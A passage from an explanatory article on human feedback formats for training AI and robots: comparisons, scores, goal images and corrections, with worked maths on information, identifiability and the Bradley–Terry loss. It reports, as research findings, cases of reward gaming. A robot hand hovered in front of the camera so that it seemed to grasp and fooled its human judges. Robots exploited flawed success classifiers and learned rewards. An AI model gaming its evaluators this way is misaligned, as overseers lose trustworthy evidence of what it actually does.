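# Restricting the form of human feedback: what each format saves and which preferences it loses

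## What a feedback format is and how a restriction saves effort

A feedback format is the set of answers that an annotator (the person giving feedback) may give when judging an AI system's behaviour, such as "A or B", a number from 1 to 10, or a push against a robot's arm. Developers train systems on these answers so that the systems behave as people want. They usually keep the permitted answers narrow because a button press takes a moment, whereas a written explanation takes minutes and requires far more machinery for a learning algorithm to use. But with a narrow format, annotators who have different reasons may give the same answer. An annotator who rejects response A because it contains a dangerous error presses the same button as one who merely dislikes its tone.

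### From a reward function to a reward model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize a reward function, which is a rule that assigns a number to behaviour. A game with a score already has such a rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that the rule is very hard to write for a household robot or a car in a busy street. A slightly wrong rule can produce absurd results. In one of the survey's examples, a system quits a game early to avoid losing points.

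Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the written rule with a learned one. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps. First, people judge samples of the system's behaviour. Developers then fit a reward model, a function that imitates those judgments. Finally, they train the system to score highly on the reward model. Developers often repeat these steps several times. Each sample is a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions or, for a language model, a complete response.

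During training, the reward model scores far more trajectories than any annotator will see. The form of the annotators' answers matters a lot because, where the answers don't determine a preference, the fitting procedure fills it in with whatever pattern happens to fit the data.

Five kinds of feedback format recur in research and products. An annotator can supply a goal state, such as a picture of the finished job. In a comparison, the annotator picks the better of two trajectories. With a longer list, the annotator can rank the items or pick the best one. In scoring, the annotator gives a single trajectory a number, and thumbs up or down is a score with two values. In a correction, the annotator changes the behaviour itself by moving the robot's arm or editing the text. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, sort formats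 by how many options the annotator has: two, a longer but countable list, or infinitely many. They observe that commercial chat systems often offer only two options.

Free language is the natural benchmark for these formats because it hardly restricts the annotator. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training signal for language models as a single bit per attempt, which records whether the attempt was right or whether it was preferred. A written critique can locate the error, name the broken constraint or suggest a repair. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much they compress such critiques, from those that keep the full text to those that keep one number. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*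 (2025) lists lost information first among the drawbacks of using a single number.

Unrestricted feedback is harder to learn from, though. Song and colleagues had a judge criticise a model's first attempt and then had the model try again. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts taught the model to use criticism, so its second attempt improved. It did little for the first attempt, which is what matters to users when no critic is available. To carry the benefit over to the first attempt, the researchers had to add training objectives, such as having the model imitate its own corrected answers.

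### An answer as a choice

Pushes, button presses and sentences look too different to share one theory. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, nevertheless treat them all as the same kind of evidence: a choice that is roughly rational given what the person wants. Their formalism needs a choice set $\mathcal{C}$, which contains the options that the person could have chosen. It needs a grounding function $\psi$, which maps each option to behaviour, because a reward function assigns numbers to trajectories and has no number for a push or a sentence. And it needs a rule for how people choose:

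$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward function, $c^*$ is the option the person chose, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks better options. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always chooses the best option. Adding a fixed amount to an option's reward multiplies the odds of choosing it by a fixed factor. A learner can use the formula to infer $r$ by starting with many candidate reward functions and, after each answer, giving more weight to the candidates under which that answer was likely.

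In a comparison the choice set is just the two trajectories on offer, $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, and each stands for itself, so the grounding function does nothing. The formula becomes

$$P(\xi_1) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_1))}{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_1)) + \exp(\beta\, r(\xi_2))}$$

which is the Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for learning from pairs. With $\beta = 1$, an annotator picks a trajectory that is better by one unit of reward 73% of the time, and one that is better by three units 95% of the time.

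Jeon and colleagues illustrate the inference with a small grid world that contains a rug. The reward function has three weights: one for staying off the rug, one for keeping it clean and one for reaching a goal. A person compares a path over the rug with a path around it and prefers the second. If the person is fully reliable, this answer eliminates the half of the candidate reward functions under which walking over the rug is good. It gives no information about the goal's weight, because both paths reach the goal.

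A correction takes more work to express. Suppose that a robot arm is following the trajectory $\xi_R$ and a person pushes it off course by $\Delta q$ at one moment. The choice set now contains every push that the person could have given. The grounding function turns each push into a full trajectory, $\psi(\Delta q) = \xi_R + A^{-1}\Delta q$, which keeps the start and end of the original path, moves the pushed point and bends the stretch around it smoothly. The matrix $A$ controls how the bend spreads. The probability of the push is then

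$$P(\Delta q) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\xi_R + A^{-1}\Delta q)\big)}{\sum_{\Delta q'} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\xi_R + A^{-1}\Delta q')\big)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible pushes $\Delta q'$. If the person is fully reliable, the corrected path must be at least as good as every path that a different push would have produced. One push does the work of a great many comparisons.

But the person never saw a list of possible pushes. The designer assumed one, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about the choice set can spoil the inference. They also describe a more modest interpretation, in which the person chose only between the path before the correction and the path after it, so the same push counts as a single comparison. How much a learner infers from a correction therefore depends partly on which options the designer assumes the person was considering.

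The same point applies to language. A robot that never moves would obey the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted the robot to stay put would have said so. A learner that models the instructions the person could have given but didn't can rule out that interpretation.

### Cheaper answers and smaller problems

A restriction can save effort by making each answer quicker and less noisy, or by shrinking the set of preferences the learner has to consider. These two savings are easy to confuse, but they fail in different ways.

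The best-known evidence on answers that take less effort comes from Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people per task. Some participants gave numbers, such as the distance between two cities. The others saw the same questions in pairs and said only which number was larger. To measure both groups' errors in the same way, Shah and colleagues converted the numbers into comparisons. For distances between cities, 46% of the converted answers were wrong, compared with 17% of the direct comparisons. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 18% and 6%. The gap was small for counting spelling mistakes, at 46% and 40%. In all seven tasks, the people who compared directly had a lower error rate and finished sooner.

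Given that result, people evidently compare two things in some way that works better than scoring each and checking which score is higher. If they did compare by scoring, the two scores would contain all the information in the comparison and more, because the comparison would be computed from the scores, and processing data cannot add information to it (the data processing inequality).

Shrinking the problem helps even if each answer is as slow and noisy as before. Shah and colleagues also worked out how error depends on the number of unknowns. If an experimenter spreads $n$ scores evenly over $d$ items, and each score carries noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the smallest achievable mean squared error per item is

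$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

In the worst case over possible qualities, the number of answers needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the number of unknowns. With enough data, the same is true of comparisons, up to a constant factor. Cutting the unknowns from 100 to 10 therefore reduces the answers needed to a tenth. The rug world has fewer unknowns because three weights describe every path, instead of each path having its own value.

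Accepting only goal states as feedback also limits which preferences a learner has to consider. If the learner sees only pictures of the finished job, it has to consider only preferences about how things end up. It can ignore the route, the speed and any damage along the way, unless the damage shows in the picture. If the person does care about the route, more pictures will not reveal that. Random noise is a less serious problem, since a developer can average it out by collecting more answers.

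### Bits per answer

Answers that take less effort to give also carry less information. A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely beforehand, and a choice among $N$ options carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits.

| Format | Possible answers | Most bits per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison, or thumbs up/down | 2 | 1 |
| Pick the best of K | K | log₂ K (2 bits for four items) |
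| Score from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Ranking of K items | K! = K × (K−1) × … × 1 | log₂ K! (4.6 bits for four items) |
| Goal state or correction | size of the choice set | log₂ of that size |
| Free language | no fixed number | no fixed limit |

A ranking of four items shows which item is preferred in each of the six pairs, but it carries only 4.6 bits because some of those preferences follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so there is no need to ask about that pair.

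The figures in the table are maximums, and real answers often carry much less information. A comparison between a good essay and gibberish carries almost none, since the learner could have predicted the outcome. Errors also reduce the information. In the circle example, if errors are random and either circle is equally likely to be the larger, a direct comparison with a 6% error rate carries about 0.67 bits about which circle is larger. A comparison reconstructed from two scores, with its 18% error rate, carries about 0.32 bits, so the narrower format gives about twice as much information about order. The scores also contain some information about absolute size, which this calculation leaves out.

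A narrower format is more efficient only when it reduces the effort per answer by a larger proportion than it reduces the information, so a wider format is sometimes better. Suppose, for illustration, that a comparison takes five seconds and yields its full one bit. A ranking of four items that yields its full 4.6 bits is then equally efficient if it takes about 23 seconds. If annotators can rank four items in 15 seconds, asking them for comparisons instead wastes their time.

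### Answers, seconds and bits per second

Efficiency can mean at least three things here. Sample efficiency counts answers: how few does the learner need to reach a given quality? A count of seconds asks how much of the annotator's time the same quality takes, which is closer to what a developer pays for. The information rate divides what an answer is worth by what it costs. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, who teach a classifier through rankings and picks, define it as

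$$R = \frac{I(\theta; o)}{\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]}$$

where $\theta$ is the thing to learn, $o$ is the annotator's answer and $I(\theta; o)$ is the number of bits that the answer is expected to yield about $\theta$. The cost is usually seconds, though one could also put mental effort there.

The best format can depend on which of these measures is used. In the model of Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, a ranking always contains at least as much information as a pick from the same list, and longer lists yield more than shorter ones. If the goal is to get the most information per answer, the best choice is therefore the longest ranking that annotators will tolerate. Measuring information per second can change that choice, because ranking four words takes people much longer than picking one.

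How much information an answer provides, in any format, also depends on what the learner already knows. Jeon and colleagues simulated a learner that could request either a demonstration, in which the person performs the task, or a comparison. Demonstrations were more useful early on, when the learner knew little about the reward, while comparisons were more useful later, for fine adjustments.

The choice between scores and comparisons depends on how noisy each format is. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a follow-up to the Mechanical Turk study, derives thresholds for this choice that depend on the two noise levels and on how widely the items differ in quality. Given enough answers, the thresholds don't depend on the number of items or answers. Shah and colleagues use their own version of the result to recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring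 the noise before choosing one.

Natural language, the least restricted format, can even take less time than a more restricted one. Bıyık reports in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that learning a user's preferences from natural language was almost twice as fast in elapsed time as learning them from pairwise comparisons. A person who compares two robot trajectories must watch both, while a person who comments needs to watch only one. Commenters also choose which aspect of the behaviour to mention, and that choice is evidence of what they care about.

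### What unlimited feedback would leave open

All of these measures apply only if the learner can eventually learn the preference, which is sometimes impossible. A preference is identifiable in a format if unlimited feedback in that format would be enough to determine it.

The choice formula for comparisons depends only on the difference between two rewards. An annotator therefore gives each answer with the same probability whether three summaries of a news article have rewards of 1, 2 and 4 or 11, 12 and 14, and no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases. This doesn't matter for choosing the best summary, but an editor deciding whether any of them is good enough to publish needs to know how high the rewards are. Scores could provide that information if annotators used the scale consistently.

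Comparisons can also miss preferences because of which pairs people see. If an annotator compares summary A with B, and C with D, but never compares across the two pairs, then C and D could both be far better than A and B or far worse. Shah and colleagues therefore require that the comparisons link all the items, directly or through others. Similarly, in the rug world, if every path on offer ends at the goal, no number of comparisons will show how much the person values reaching it. Including paths that end elsewhere would fix this without changing the format.

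More data cannot always recover the preferences a format loses. Casper and colleagues note that many different reward models can fit the same feedback even in the limit of infinite data, and later work has produced formal results on which preferences particular formats lose. A format's expressiveness is the range of preferences that its answers can distinguish. Expressiveness is separate from efficiency, because a format can let a reward model learn other preferences very quickly but never learn the one that matters.

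### The claimed trade-off

Casper and colleagues write that RLHF suffers from "a tradeoff between the richness and efficiency of feedback types". They class this as a fundamental limitation, by which they mean that overcoming it would require a method that is no longer RLHF. In their account, comparisons give no precise information about how strong a preference is. Scores are more expressive but take more thought, and annotators use the scale inconsistently. Corrections take effort and skill. Language conveys a lot per answer but is hard to turn into a reward model.

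Their stated reason for calling the trade-off unavoidable is that "richer annotations require more effort". This supports the claim that a richer answer takes the annotator more effort, but not the stronger claim that a richer format conveys less information per unit of effort, because the extra effort may yield a more than proportional gain in information. Bıyık's result counts against the stronger claim, at least for robots whose trajectories take time to watch. The Mechanical Turk experiments lend it some support for quantities such as distance and area, which people compare far better than they estimate. Neither case shows what is typical when people judge a conversation, a computer program or a robot's conduct in a kitchen. Finding that out requires measuring how much effort each format takes and identifying which preferences the easier answers fail to convey.

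## Choosing a goal state: robots taught from pictures of success

In the narrowest feedback format, the annotator only shows or picks the state the robot should reach. For example, someone who wants a drawer open supplies a photograph of the open drawer. The annotator doesn't need to know how the robot should open it, so the format suits people who can't operate the robot or write a reward function.

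Suppose that a robot's surroundings can be in 1,024 different states. Picking one of them as the goal takes

$$\log_2 1024 = 10 \text{ bits}$$

which ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can supply. Ranking all the states from best to worst takes

$$\log_2(1024!) \approx 8{,}770 \text{ bits}$$

If each comparison takes five seconds and yields at most one bit, the full ranking would take more than 12 hours and the ten questions less than a minute. A option between these two is to have the annotator sort every state into success or failure, which takes up to 1,024 bits. A set of photographs of success is a small sample from such a sorting, and the learner has to infer the rest.

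The goal is this cheap because the designer has filled in the other 8,760 bits by assumption: one state is good, the others are equally bad, and nothing else matters. As a reward function for a trajectory $\xi$ that ends in the state $s_T$, the assumption is

$$r(\xi) = u(s_T)$$

where $u$ assigns a number to each state. Any two trajectories with the same last state then have the same reward, which is why pictures of the goal are blind to the route. A full ranking of the 1,024 states would have the same blind spot.

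A photograph of a laid table doesn't show whether breaking a glass in the next room counts against the robot, or how much breakage is acceptable to save a minute. A table with three of its four places laid counts the same as an empty one, because neither matches the photograph. If the robot also has a photograph of a clean kitchen but only has time for one job, the pictures don't show which job matters more. A designer can recover some of this information by including more in the state, such as a clock or the contents of the next room. The annotator must then supply examples that vary in those respects, so the format saves less effort.

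### Goal images and yes-or-no questions

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for every state the robot visits. Researchers usually get this from pictures by using a success classifier, a model that takes a camera image and returns the probability that the task is done. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, trained one on photographs of the finished task and used its output as the reward.

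A classifier that stays fixed while the robot trains tends to fail. It learns from images of success and images of the robot's first clumsy attempts, and it may separate the two groups perfectly. Training then changes the policy, the rule by which the robot picks its actions, so that the robot reaches images with higher scores. But the classifier wrongly gives high scores to some images unlike those it learned from, perhaps because the arm hides the object or stands at an odd angle. Because training favors high scores, the robot ends up repeating a pose that the classifier wrongly scores as success.

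Singh and colleagues combined two remedies. The first comes from VICE, a 2018 method that keeps adding images from the robot's latest attempts to the classifier's examples of failure. An image that mistakenly gets a high score is soon added to the failures, and its score drops. But as the robot improves, images of real successes are added to the failures too.

The second remedy is to ask the annotator from time to time whether an image from the robot's recent experience shows success. The system picks the images that the classifier rates most likely to be successes, because training is steering the robot towards those states. Random images would mostly show obvious failures, so the answers would add almost no information. A "no" removes a false target before the robot settles on it, and a "yes" adds an example of success achieved by the robot itself, which may look different from the original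 photographs.

Singh and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over an object and placing a book on a shelf. Each task used 80 goal images, 25, 50 or 75 yes-or-no answers, and one to four hours of robot practice. The baselines included a fixed classifier and one that received fresh failures but no answers. With both remedies, the robot succeeded in 100% of test trials on all three tasks. The answers contributed at most 75 bits per task, very few compared with the number of images the robot produced in training.

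Repeated questions correct the classifier only where the annotator can see the mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a well-known case from 2017 in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged short clips of its behaviour from a single camera angle. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was grasping the object. More answers based on the same view would have reinforced the error, but a side view would have exposed it without any change to the feedback format.

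Larger models have not eliminated the classifier's own mistakes. *CriticHack* (2026) trained simulated robots with rewards from Robometer and RoboReward-8B, two learned models that judge success from images. At the start, the robot succeeded at a drawer task in 17.2% of attempts and acted on the wrong object in 14.1%. Both figures rose in all five training runs with Robometer and in three with RoboReward-8B. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose at least as much but wrong-object failures did not change, so the learned rewards were at fault.

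Robometer's published recipe ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. Of the real successes, 73% passed that threshold, as did 89% of the failures in which the robot used the wrong object. If those were the only two possible outcomes, passing the threshold would be slight evidence that the robot had used the wrong object. Asking a person the kind of question Singh and colleagues asked should catch this error, because the failures score highly and a person can see which object moved.

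*EvoHIL* (2026) updates the success classifier during training but guards more carefully against false alarms. The classifier's score must stay above a high threshold for several frames in a row before the robot receives a reward. An image counts as a success in the training data only if a person explicitly confirms it. If the classifier triggers a reward and nobody confirms it, the image is labeled a failure, so the classifier does not learn to repeat its own confident mistakes. People sometimes confirm late or forget to confirm, so some real successes are also labeled failures. *EvoHIL* accepts this bias because a false success ends the attempt and corrupts what the robot learns from it.

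### Success as a prediction

A success classifier can recognise the finished job, but it gives little guidance when the robot is still far from finishing. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) instead trains a classifier to predict whether the robot will succeed later. The annotator still supplies only examples of success, and the method has no separate reward function.

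Write $C(s,a)$ for the classifier's output when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $e_t = 1$ mean that the state at time $t$ solves the task. Eysenbach and colleagues set up the training so that the ratio $C/(1-C)$ estimates the probability of future success, with later success counting for less. A perfect classifier satisfies

$$\frac{C(s_t,a_t)}{1-C(s_t,a_t)} = (1-\gamma)\,p(e_t=1 \mid s_t) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{C(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})}{1-C(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})}\right]$$

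where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that the designer chooses. The first term on the right covers success now. The second covers success later, as judged by the classifier's own prediction one step ahead. Hence the method's name, recursive classification.

Training pushes the output towards 1 on the success examples and towards 0 on ordinary states from the robot's experience, but it raises the target for an ordinary state if the prediction for the next state is high. High predictions therefore spread backwards from the examples. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the ratio is 1 for a success state in which the robot can remain, 0.99 one step earlier, 0.90 ten steps earlier and 0.37 a hundred steps earlier.

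These numbers reflect a preference about speed that no annotator expressed. A ten-step route that works half the time is worth 0.45, more than a hundred-step route that always works. With $\gamma = 0.999$ the values become 0.50 and 0.90, so the slower route scores higher. The pictures of success are the same in both cases and can't express how to trade speed against reliability, so the discount factor $\gamma$ determines that trade-off.

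Eysenbach and colleagues also found an ambiguity in the examples themselves. Suppose a person tidies objects onto shelves and supplies 100 photographs of success, 80 with the object on the upper shelf and 20 with it on the lower one. If the person tried the upper shelf 160 times and the lower one 20 times, the upper shelf works half the time and the lower one always works. If the person tried each shelf 80 times, the upper one always works and the lower one works a quarter of the time. The photographs cannot distinguish these histories. In general,

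$$p(e=1 \mid s) = \frac{p_U(s \mid e=1)}{p_U(s)}\; p_U(e=1)$$

where $p_U$ describes the states that the person visited. The photographs are samples from $p_U(s \mid e=1)$, and they reveal nothing about $p_U(s)$.

Any method that learns from success examples alone must assume something about how often the person visited each state, $p_U(s)$. The common assumption is that the person visited each state as often as the robot did, although people and robots have different bodies. If a person tidies mostly at eye level while the robot works near the floor, the learner would rate high shelves as more satisfactory, even though they are harder for the robot to reach. Eysenbach and colleagues analyse a cautious alternative that plans for the least favourable $p_U(s)$. It gives extra weight to success examples that the robot rarely reaches, so the best policy visits many kinds of success instead of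 only the easiest. In a small navigation test with two clusters of success states, a learner with a fixed set of experience went straight to the nearer cluster, while one that kept collecting new experience, which approximates the cautious version, visited both.

The main experiments used seven simulated manipulation tasks with 200 success examples each. Eysenbach and colleagues report total reward instead of success rates, using each task's standard reward function, which the learners never saw. They compared recursive classification with five earlier methods. Four of these, including VICE, first learn a reward function and then train on it. Recursive classification earned the most reward on every task. It learned to pick objects from a bin and to hammer a nail, two tasks on which none of the earlier methods made any progress. The best earlier method improved only on the two easiest tasks.

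In another test, the robot used camera images to reach for an object whose size changed with every attempt, so it could never reproduce a scene from the examples. It still learned the task, which suggests that it had learned something more general than how to match the example images. Both the new method and the baselines failed on harder image-based tasks. The method also failed when Eysenbach and colleagues gave it complete expert trajectories. The format has no way to mark a state as a step toward the goal, so the method presumably treated every intermediate state as an example of success.

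### Answers that only steer exploration

Both designs so far turn the annotator's input into the thing that the robot maximises, so a wrong answer can become a wrong target. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, remove that link. Their method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), starts from a given goal state $g$ and repeats five steps:

1. The system shows an annotator two states that the robot has already visited and asks which is nearer the goal.
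2. From the answers it fits an estimated distance $f(s,g)$, using the Bradley–Terry model.
3. It picks a visited state for the robot to return to, called a breadcrumb. States with a shorter estimated distance have a better chance.
4. The robot goes to the breadcrumb and moves at random from there, which adds new states to its record.
5. The policy learns by imitating the robot's own trajectories, with each one relabelled as a correct demonstration of how to reach the place where it ended.

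The relabelling in the last step is called hindsight. If a robot sets out for the cupboard but ends up at the fridge, its path is still an example of how to reach the fridge, whatever the annotators said.

The answers matter only in the choice of breadcrumb, which follows

$$p(s \mid g) = \frac{\exp(-\alpha f(s,g))}{\sum_{s'} \exp(-\alpha f(s',g))}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far the system trusts the estimate. Take $\alpha = 1$ and three states with estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3. The robot returns to them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the annotators got the order backwards and the third state is really the nearest, the robot still starts from it once in every eleven attempts. Bad answers waste practice, but they don't change what counts as reaching the goal.

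A policy that maximises a reward model can get stuck at the nearest apparent optimum when the goal is elsewhere. Torne and colleagues added noise to the answers in a simulated building with four rooms, and the estimated distance to the goal then had three separate low points, only one of them at the goal. HuGE sent the robot to all three and learned a route to each. With more noise, the robot needed more practice but still succeeded. Torné Villasevil (2023), in a master's thesis on an earlier version of the method, ran the four-room task with answers from two people. HuGE learned the task from 660 answers, while a reward model trained on the same number did not produce a working policy.

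On six simulated tasks, Torne and colleagues used a program in place of the annotator. They plot success rates only as curves, but they also report how far from the goal the robot ended up, in units that differ from task to task:

| Task | HuGE | Reward model from comparisons | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pushing a puck past walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
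| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Building a small tower | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

HuGE beat the reward model on every task, by a wide margin where the robot had to complete several steps in order. The hand-written reward did slightly better than HuGE in the maze. That reward was the same simple measure that generated the program's answers, so nobody had tuned it for reinforcement learning. A more careful designer might have narrowed the gap on the other tasks.

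For the kitchen, where the robot had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet, Torne and colleagues also recruited 109 volunteers in 13 countries, who gave 2,678 answers. Thirty answers took a person less than two minutes on average, so the full set took about three hours of human time. The robot learned faster from these answers than from the program's. On a real robot arm, one annotator gave about 130 answers for a pick-and-place task and 150 for drawing the letter U. Both runs started from five demonstrations. Comparisons were enough to guide the robot's practice at drawing, but the task had no automatic measure of quality, so two people scored the results from 0 to 10.

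Comparing states required fewer human answers than picking them. In an older method, dynamical distance learning, a person chooses the state from which the robot should explore, and the system uses that choice directly. HuGE needed 40% fewer answers than this when the system asked every 15 or 100 attempts, and 59% fewer when it asked every 500, because it fits a general estimate of distance that remains useful when nobody is answering. Asking less often saves answers but means the robot needs more practice before it succeeds, which is usually worthwhile for a simulated robot but often not for a real one.

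HuGE also needed someone or something to put the objects back after each attempt. In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) removed most of that work by having the robot alternate between reaching the goal and returning to the start. Their system, GEAR, also checks whether the robot can reach a breadcrumb from where it is. Without this check, HuGE often chose unreachable breadcrumbs and the robot got trapped. In simulation, GEAR outperformed HuGE and a version of VICE's goal classifier.

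A wheeled robot learned to cross a furnished room with 453 answers from 40 people over eight hours, and an arm learned to push a bowl with 200 answers from 22 people in one hour. Both robots also started with about ten human demonstrations. Balsells and colleagues paid their online workers $0.50 for twelve questions, and at that rate the 453 answers cost about $19.

### What the person must still specify

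Torne and colleagues describe the policies that HuGE learns as unbiased, because no human error enters the imitation step. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because with useless answers the robot explores more or less at random, and they themselves consider undirected exploration intractable in large spaces. Even if the robot would eventually reach the goal, it may take too long to be practical.

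Imitating oneself also introduces a bias. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, point out that hindsight relabelling treats every failure as a success at reaching some other goal. The robot never learns that its actions were a poor way to reach the original goal, so bad early habits can reinforce themselves. In their method, the robot still imitates each trajectory as a route to the place it reached, but if that place is far from the intended goal, it also becomes less likely to repeat those actions when pursuing the intended goal. The method uses a learned measure of similarity to judge what counts as far, so the correction needs no human answers. In their experiments, it matched or beat the leading methods that rely on relabelling.

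No version of this design protects against a wrong goal. People can judge which state is nearer the goal only after someone has supplied the goal, and a robot that tolerates bad answers will reach a badly chosen goal as dependably as a good one. The robot must also be able to observe the goal. Zhang and colleagues say their method cannot take abstract goals or rules about the order of events unless someone first translates them into observable states, waypoints or checkable properties of a trajectory.

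Keeping the annotator's answers out of the policy blocks careless answers, but it also blocks some preferences the annotator might want to convey. Suppose an annotator dislikes spilled water and always votes against states with a puddle. The robot will then practise less often from those states. But if it finds a route to the goal that spills water and mops it up, the imitation step will teach that route like any other. An annotator who judged whole trajectories could reject the route itself. Practice also carries risks, and Balsells and colleagues list unsafe exploration first among GEAR's limitations.

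Recent robot systems tend to keep the success classifier and add demonstrations or human interventions to show the robot how to reach the goal. *HACTS* (2025) trained a classifier for closing a rubbish bin on 200 images of success and around 1,000 of failure, and combined it with 20 demonstrations and frequent short corrections from a person. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a real robot that goes too long without a success can deteriorate until recovery is almost impossible. Its operators therefore supply demonstrations, restart the robot in situations where it often fails, and guide it by hand when it cannot find the right movement. In *PAKT* (2026), the reward is 1 when the classifier's score exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise, regardless of the route the robot took. An operator takes over whenever the movement becomes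 unsafe, and the robot also learns from these interventions.

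## Pairwise comparisons: from Atari games to language models

Almost anyone can watch a robot's two attempts and pick the one that looks more like a backflip, but a reward function for a backflip is hard to write, and few people could steer a robot through the movement. A picture of the final state can't specify a backflip either, because the robot starts and ends standing up. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

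A person could instead reward the robot directly while it practises, but reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of practice, too many for anyone to watch. Christiano and colleagues had people judge less than 1% of the practice and used a reward model to score the rest.

### Clips, answers and the training loop

Annotators saw two video clips at a time, each one to two seconds long, and pressed a key for left, right, tie or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. Most annotators were contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm. They had a short description of each task and took three to five seconds per answer.

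The researchers ran the three steps of RLHF at the same time. While the robot or game-playing program practised, the system kept sending annotators new pairs of clips and refitting the reward model to all the answers so far.

The reward model was a neural network that gave a number to each moment, and a clip's reward was the sum over its moments. A single comparison doesn't show which moment made a clip better, so the network has to learn this from many clips in which similar moments recur.

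Asking people for comparisons throughout training mattered a lot. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the table-tennis game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced very long rallies.

### The Bradley–Terry probability and one update

Suppose that each clip has a positive strength $w$, and that the odds of an annotator choosing clip 1 over clip 2 are $w_1$ to $w_2$. Odds multiply along a chain: if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A beats C at 6 to 1. Rewards, however, add up over the moments of a clip. The exponential function turns sums into products, so setting $w = e^{R}$, where $R$ is the clip's total reward, reconciles the two. The result is the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta = 1$, which gives the probability of choosing clip 1 in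 terms of the gap $d$ between the totals:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = R_1 - R_2$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. Multiplying thousands of probabilities is awkward, so the algorithm minimizes the sum of their negative logarithms instead. The loss for one answer is $-\ln P$ if the annotator chose clip 1 and $-\ln(1-P)$ if the annotator chose clip 2.

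The slope of this loss determines the update. After a vote for clip 1, the gap $d$ grows in proportion to $1-P$, and after a vote for clip 2 it shrinks in proportion to $P$. With a step size of 1, a single answer has these effects:

| Gap before | Predicted chance of clip 1 | Loss if clip 1 chosen | Gap after | Loss if clip 2 chosen | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
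| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.27 | 1.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 2.05 |

At a gap of 3, an answer that contradicts the prediction moves the model about 20 times as far as one that confirms it, so accidental answers would distort the model a lot. Christiano and colleagues limited this by assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability then never exceeds 95%, which caps the loss on any single answer at about 3.0.

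### Why only differences can be learned

Because the loss depends only on the gap, comparisons leave the overall level of reward undetermined, as with the three news summaries. When the two clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every moment doesn't change the loss either. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to average zero.

Adding the same amount to every step's reward is harmless if every attempt lasts equally long, because each attempt's total rises equally. But it can reverse the task if the robot's behaviour determines when an attempt ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, so it does best by hurrying. If every step earns two more points, the robot gains a point each time it moves and does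 best by never arriving. If people judge clips by their summed reward, both reward functions fit their answers equally well.

Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings from their tasks, although their stated reason was that an ending reveals information about the goal. The size of the difference between two clips, unlike the overall level, does affect the answers, but only because annotators are inconsistent. If they always chose the better clip, gaps of 1 and 3 would produce identical answers.

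### Results against the true reward

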